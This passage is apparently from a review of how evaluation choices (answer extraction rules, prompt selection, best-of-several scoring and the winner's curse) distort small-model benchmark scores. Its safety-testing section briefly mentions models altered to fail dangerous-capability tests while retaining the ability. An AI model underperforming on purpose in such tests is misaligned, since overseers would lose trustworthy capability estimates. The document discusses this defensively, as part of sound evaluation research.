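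format share = (reported gain − corrected gain) / reported gain

Lyu pooled 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge. Each comparison had a clearly positive reported gain and enough answers that the new rule could read. The reported gain averaged 22.5 points and the corrected gain averaged 4.0. The format share was 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

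The effect on the baseline is clearest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, with the prompt that asked for a box:

| Extraction rule | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 24.0% | 55.8% | +31.8 |
| Box or text | 53.6% | 57.4% | +3.8 |

The rules give the trained model nearly the same score, so almost all the difference in the gain comes from the base model's score. Lyu also cites an essay by Chandak and colleagues, who compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with the official scores. Most of the papers reported scores below the official ones.

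The 82% estimate depends on Lyu's own rule, so Lyu also had language models read 2,720 of the responses without the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each one. This put the format share at 77%. The original estimate fell from 82% to 75% when Lyu included every comparison with a nonzero reported gain, positive or negative.

### Where the format share is much smaller

The 82% depends heavily on the extraction rule. Most of the reported gain came from rules that look for a box first. One of these, from Qwen2.5-Math's test software, also searches the text for a letter, and its format share was 56%. On ARC-Challenge, with the prompt that asked for a box, the measured gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 30.6 points under the box-only rules. For the same responses, it was 1.0 point under the Qwen2.5-Math rule and 9.8 points under Lyu's rule.

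Lyu concludes that 9.8 points is too high, because the new rule missed some of the base model's answers. The independent readers found the two versions equally accurate on a sample of 80 questions.

The result also did not hold for a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, the format share was only 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). When asked for a box, the base model already used one in 99.2% of its responses. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% for this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. But the pair also differed in its training method, so size may not be the reason.

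Free-form mathematics is the most important exception for arithmetic. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both the base and trained models put 96% to 97% of their readable answers in boxes. Across the eight comparisons with clear gains, the average gain was 9.7 points under the box-only rules and 9.6 under Lyu's rule. The 82% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to GSM8K gains.

The rule used to extract answers can make an arithmetic gain look smaller than it is. In four GSM8K comparisons, the average gain was 9.1 points with a widely used rule that takes the last number in the response, and 11.9 points with Lyu's rule.

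The study also does not estimate how much of any published gain is due to format. Lyu generated new responses with new prompts and applied the box-first rules to tests for which the rules' developers had not used them.

### Random rewards as a control

Some experiments train a model with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. These experiments serve as a control, because any gain shows how much the score can rise without that information.

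Wu and colleagues found that training with random rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or made it worse. Lyu describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for producing any boxed answer, right or wrong. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. At least for this model, a large gain after training is weak evidence of better reasoning unless the study also tests rewards that don't depend on correctness.

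Researchers disagree about why random rewards sometimes help. Wu and colleagues think that training first teaches the format and then brings out memorized answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models and argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation. They say Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a detail of the training algorithm that favors responses the model already considers likely. Oertell and colleagues instead blame the algorithm's shortcuts and flaws in the evaluation. They also found that random rewards could make models worse.

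An experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize adds to the disagreement. Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when the rewards for half of the questions were reversed, which made the rewards no more informative than random ones. With 40% reversed, it still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. So random rewards don't reliably teach even the answer format.

### Gains beyond a corrected baseline

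Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 operations to avoid memorized questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions that took five or ten steps, and kept another 300 of each length for validation. They rewarded each answer from 0 to 1 based on how close it was to the correct value, because many correct values were long decimals that the model would rarely match exactly.

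Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. When correct answers were rewarded, the model's average reward also rose above the best it had achieved in 16 attempts at each problem before training.

That baseline is demanding because if the untrained model sometimes wrote an unreadable answer, one of its other attempts would often have been readable. Learning the format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, and the new expressions rule out memorized answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not exceed its 16-attempt baseline even with correct rewards, so the result doesn't hold for every model of this size.

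### The value of finishing an answer

Some changes in format are real improvements rather than artifacts. Training that stops a model from repeating the question until it runs out of tokens helps its users, even if a different prompt would have had the same effect. A developer building a chatbot will normally use a chat template, so the gain measured with the template is the relevant one for that developer.

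An early test by Lyu shows such an improvement. With a different prompt on MMLU, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses before training and 24% after. When it gave a readable answer, its accuracy barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%. The trained model scored 12.4 points higher under Lyu's rule, mainly because it gave readable answers more often. The format share was only 31% because the calculation doesn't count a missing answer as a format difference.

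Moving an answer from a sentence into a box helps only software that looks for a box, since a person can read "The correct answer is B" just as easily. Changing the software's extraction rule would usually take much less work than training the model again. A box can still be useful when the software is hard to change, but it isn't evidence that the model reasons better.

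## One prompt for all, the best prompt for each, or several prompts

Researchers comparing models can give every model the same prompt, search for the best prompt for each, or run every model on several prompts and report the average or the range. Using the same prompt measures how models do under one set of conditions. Searching for the best prompt measures what each model can do with a well-chosen prompt, and averaging over several estimates how well a model works for someone who hasn't tuned the prompt.

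The answers can differ a lot, as in the GSM8K scores that Pushkin and colleagues measured for two small models. The scores with examples in the prompt are each model's best over several settings.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| GSM8K exemplars | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| Best of the three | 86.1% | 81.4% |
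| Average of the three | 81.4% | 76.3% |

Mathstral leads Llama by 16.5 points with the bare question, but trails by 6.1 with exemplars. When each model gets its best prompt, Mathstral leads by 4.7. All three measurements are correct. Llama is the better choice for someone whose software always inserts GSM8K's exemplars, while Mathstral is better if the user can choose the prompt.

### The same prompt for every model

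A fixed protocol takes little effort, is easy to repeat and is hard to bias toward one model, because nobody can work harder on one model's prompt than on another's. It is also the right test when the conditions of use are fixed, as in software that sends one prompt and reads the last line of the reply.

Its weakness is that whoever picks the prompt also influences the ranking. In Manik and Wang's test, adding exemplars erased one Gemma model's 10-point lead over a much smaller one. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, looked for such effects in 16 open models, from 80 million to 15 billion parameters. They used simple language tasks and harder reasoning tasks, with about 175 to 240 paraphrases of each task's instruction. On one reasoning task, T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, came first of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Changing "excludes"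 to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5's score by 28 points on average and raised the 3-billion-parameter version's by 46.

Some of the reshuffling is due to chance. Each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost 10 points, and the most striking reversals come from the pair that disagreed most out of thousands. But the differences between paraphrases were statistically significant on 21 of 25 tasks, so chance can't explain all of the reshuffling.

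A benchmark's own prompt can also skew scores. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on the simple language tasks, the original instruction beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest of the four models, it did so by an average of 21 points. A score under the official prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the results users get with their own prompts.

### Averages and ranges

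Averaging over prompts keeps any single wording from deciding the result. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers presenting a new model, and it suits a chatbot, whose users phrase things differently. The average can also reverse a conclusion based on the best prompt. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest best-prompt score, at 74%, but their averages were only 17% and 15%.

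To reward models that are both strong and steady, the team proposes a combined score:

combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

Falcon scores 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. A model with a best score of 60% and an average of 55% would score 0.57, well above Falcon despite its lower peak. The formula is one reasonable way to balance peak performance against steadiness, but it isn't necessarily the right one for a particular user.

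The case against averaging is that the result depends on which prompts are in the pool. This is a serious problem in arithmetic, where some prompts allow written working and others forbid it. In the tests by He and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B scored 8.4% with a direct prompt and 78.1% with a CoT prompt. Its average would be about 43% in a pool with equal numbers of each kind, and 64% in a pool with four CoT prompts for every direct one. Neither average is close to the accuracy a user would get with either prompt. Averages over arithmetic prompts make sense only when they are calculated separately for direct and CoT prompts.

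A range also tends to widen as prompts are added, so two models' ranges are comparable only if both models were tested on the same prompts.

A single run through the questions is enough to estimate a model's average score across paraphrases. For the OpenAI models, the team did this by drawing a random paraphrase for each question, and they repeated the process 20 times to steady the estimate. The paraphrases don't need careful checking, either. Another language model wrote them, and removing the 10% to 16% that a person judged faulty hardly changed how the models ranked.

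### The highest score from several protocols

Looking for each model's best prompt avoids penalising a model for a format it handles badly. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI, uses this approach to follow 801-30B-A3B through its training. This model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. It is larger than the small models considered so far, but the method would work at any size.

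The team tested saved copies of the base model, called checkpoints, under every available protocol and kept the highest score on each benchmark. A protocol combines a way of scoring, a number of exemplars, an answer format and a matching rule. Three of the protocols suit GSM8K:

| Protocol | Exemplars | Answer format | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-shot CoT | Eight, with working | "The answer is N." | Strict format, exact match |
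| 0-shot answer-is | None | Told to end with "the answer is X" | Extracted answer, exact match |
| 0-shot boxed | None | Told to use a LaTeX box | Extracted answer, exact match |

Taking the maximum allows for the possibility that a checkpoint has learned to solve problems but not yet to present the answers in a certain way. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the ranking of the protocols changed during training, so a team that followed only one could have mistaken a change in how the model handled that format for a change in its programming ability.

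For its comparison with other base models, the team mostly went back to a fixed protocol. On GSM8K, it used no exemplars, greedy decoding, a limit of 2,048 tokens and exact-match scoring. The exception was Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which the team found especially sensitive to prompting. For this model, the team tried several prompts and protocols and used the highest score.

| Base model | GSM8K | How measured |
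|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B | 92.80% | Fixed protocol |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 91.36% | Fixed protocol |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 90.14% | Fixed protocol |
| Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B | 88.86% | Fixed protocol |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 87.72% | Fixed protocol |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 82.79% | Fixed protocol |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 68.46% | Best of several |

The exception can only have helped Gemma, so it doesn't explain Gemma's last place. The comparison doesn't show how much the other models would have gained from the same treatment. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the highest average over all 13 benchmarks but came fifth on GSM8K, which suggests this prompt may not have suited it. 801-30B-A3B may have had an advantage with zero-shot prompts because the last stage of its training included examples of following instructions. Its lead over second place is 1.4 points, within the unpaired margin of 2.1.

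Best-prompt scores face two general objections. The search for the best prompt has no natural end, because someone may always find a better one. Also, the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if each score is unbiased.

### How much luck a maximum adds

Suppose five prompts are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about the standard error of a GSM8K score near 50%. Some prompts will be lucky and some unlucky. Choosing the highest score means choosing a prompt that was probably lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For K equally good prompts with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected overstatement is

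κ_K × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and κ_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. For five it is 1.16, so the best score is expected to be 1.16 × 1.4 = 1.6 points too high. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of prompts and quickly as the test shrinks:

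| Prompts tried | κ | Overstatement, 1,319 questions | Overstatement, 238 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.5 points | 5.7 points |

These figures are somewhat too high for prompts tested on the same questions, because errors that all the prompts share don't affect which one scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons implies, the overstatement for five prompts falls from 1.6 points to about 1.2.

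The overstatement also shrinks when some prompts really are better. If the true scores of the five prompts vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best observed score will be about 2.3 points above the group's average, and half of that lead will be luck. When one prompt beats the rest by 30 points, which can happen if the others produce unreadable answers, luck plays almost no part in the choice. The winner's curse matters mainly when researchers choose among good prompts and report an improvement of 2 or 3 points.

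Hu and Tang show how much reusing the same few questions to choose a prompt can inflate its score on those questions. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote four new versions of its own instruction in each of 20 rounds, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set. They ran this on GSM8K and on two tests of sorting questions into categories, and repeated one of the sorting tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. The final scores on the selection questions were 13 to 20 points higher than on 600 held-out questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. On GSM8K, no version of the procedure raised the held-out score by more than 3.1 points.

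The same thing happened with GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts automatically. Qwen3.5-4B already scored about 95% on GSM8K. Using 16 validation questions, GEPA reported a 6.2-point improvement, but on held-out questions the new prompt scored 0.9 points lower than the old one.

The winner's curse also affects rankings made with a fixed protocol, because the top model is selected for its high score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top-ranked model's score was off by 2.4 points on average. The error is smaller on full benchmarks but doesn't disappear. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, they estimate that the leaders' 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

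### Separate questions for choosing and reporting

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. The chosen prompt may have scored well on the first set partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the second. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the questions, because the bias comes from the researcher's choice of prompt.

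Researchers could choose a prompt using GSM8K's thousands of training questions and keep the whole test set for the reported score. But some developers train their models on those questions and their solutions. A model may then do well on them under any reasonable prompt, which makes it hard to see which prompt is best. Choosing the prompt on half of the test set and reporting the score on the other half avoids this problem, but leaves only about 660 questions for the report. The margin of error for a score near 50% then widens from 2.7 points to 3.8. Researchers can recover most of the lost precision by repeating the process with the halves swapped and averaging the two scores.

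The two halves of the questions may favour different prompts, so the average describes the procedure of choosing a prompt on one half and using it on new questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluation of a tuned system should measure this procedure. They searched for prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. When they picked the best prompt and reported its score on the same questions, the score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method.

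Not all of that difference is luck, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, with nearly equal weights, and would be lower than the best prompt's score even without noise. A fairer comparison uses another of the paper's methods, which repeatedly picked the best prompt on some questions and scored it on the rest. The resulting scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than those from picking and scoring on the same questions. Luck probably accounts for slightly less than this drop, since a choice based on fewer questions is a little worse.

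Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 held-out questions removed the average overstatement from the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) also reports that prompt rankings are unstable on small sets of questions.

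### Equal effort for every model

Best-prompt scores are comparable only if the search for a prompt was similarly thorough for each model. A developer who tries 16 equally good prompts on GSM8K and compares the best result with a rival's single run gets an expected lead of up to 2.5 points from chance alone. Testing the chosen prompt on held-out questions removes that lead, but if some prompts are better than others, a longer search still gives a real advantage.

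*One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows how much unequal effort in choosing prompts can affect model rankings, though it does not test arithmetic. It covers six embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, on 11 tasks with about 40 prompts per task. Favourable prompts could lift a model from last place to first, and if only one developer tuned a prompt, the ranking could shift by several places.

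Equal effort is hard to define. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same token budgets for the search. This is fair in tokens used, but a model that writes long solutions gets through fewer prompts. Giving each model the same number of prompts avoids this, but whoever writes the prompts may know one model's habits better than another's. Researchers also have to divide the budget between trying more prompts and testing each one on more questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments with GEPA, using 16 validation questions instead of 256 allowed about ten times as much search for the same number of model calls, and the held-out gains were about equal.

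The same principle applies to two versions of one model, such as the base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The measured gap between them depended heavily on the prompt. Giving each version the better of two prompts is fairer than giving both the same one, but two is still very few prompts to try.

### Low scores in safety tests

Developers also test whether models can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack, before deciding how to release them. In these tests, a score that is too low is usually a worse mistake than one that is too high. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines capability elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. That effort can include further training and more computation as well as better prompts.

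The paper gives two main reasons for active elicitation. If a developer releases a model after a weak test, someone may later find a technique that reveals an ability the safeguards weren't built for. Active elicitation also helps check that nobody has altered the model to fail the tests while keeping the ability.

A weak test can greatly understate a small model's arithmetic ability. Gemma 3 4B scored 8% on GSM8K with a direct prompt, but He and colleagues got 74% from it without changing the prompt. Taking the best score across several prompts adds a point or two by luck, but this is small compared with a 66-point underestimate, and overestimating ability is the more cautious error in safety testing. Best-prompt testing therefore makes more sense for safety than for leaderboards, where one point can change the order.

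Even so, a low best score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a longer search might have found a prompt that shows it. According to the DeepMind paper, there is no clear point at which to stop searching. One cautious rule is to search harder than any likely attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and doesn't specify how much effort is enough.

Readers can't judge how hard evaluators tried if papers don't describe the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) collected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The evaluation date appeared in 18.4% of full texts. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead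 of the models tested.

The audit covers only what papers report, so it can't show how many of their findings would change under better conditions. But details such as whether a thinking mode was on are known to affect arithmetic results. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for authors to complete.

### A minimum report for small-model arithmetic

Most papers would need to add only a few lines to report a result on GSM8K or a similar benchmark fully. The example below is for an invented 3-billion-parameter model tested on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

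| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Direct score and response length | 12.0% (158 right), median 4 tokens |
| CoT score and response length | 71.0% (937 right), median 212 tokens |
| Gain with a paired 95% interval | +59.1 ± 2.8 points; 800 questions right only with CoT, 21 only with the direct prompt |
| Exemplars | None |
| Prompt and template | Full text of both prompts; the model's own chat template; thinking mode off |
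| Decoding and token limit | Greedy; 32 tokens for direct answers, 4,096 for CoT; 0.3% and 0.8% of responses reached the limit |
| Extraction rule | Number in the last box, or else the number after "the answer is" |
| Responses with no readable answer | 0.5% direct, 0.9% CoT |
| How the prompts were chosen | Best of four for each condition, on 300 separate questions |

If the prompt has exemplars, the report should include their text and order, and a score without them under the same instructions. A comparison of several models needs these details for each one, especially the share of unreadable answers, because an average can hide one model that failed almost every time. Publishing the raw responses is better still, because other researchers can then apply a different extraction rule, or calculate a paired interval for any two conditions, without running the models again.
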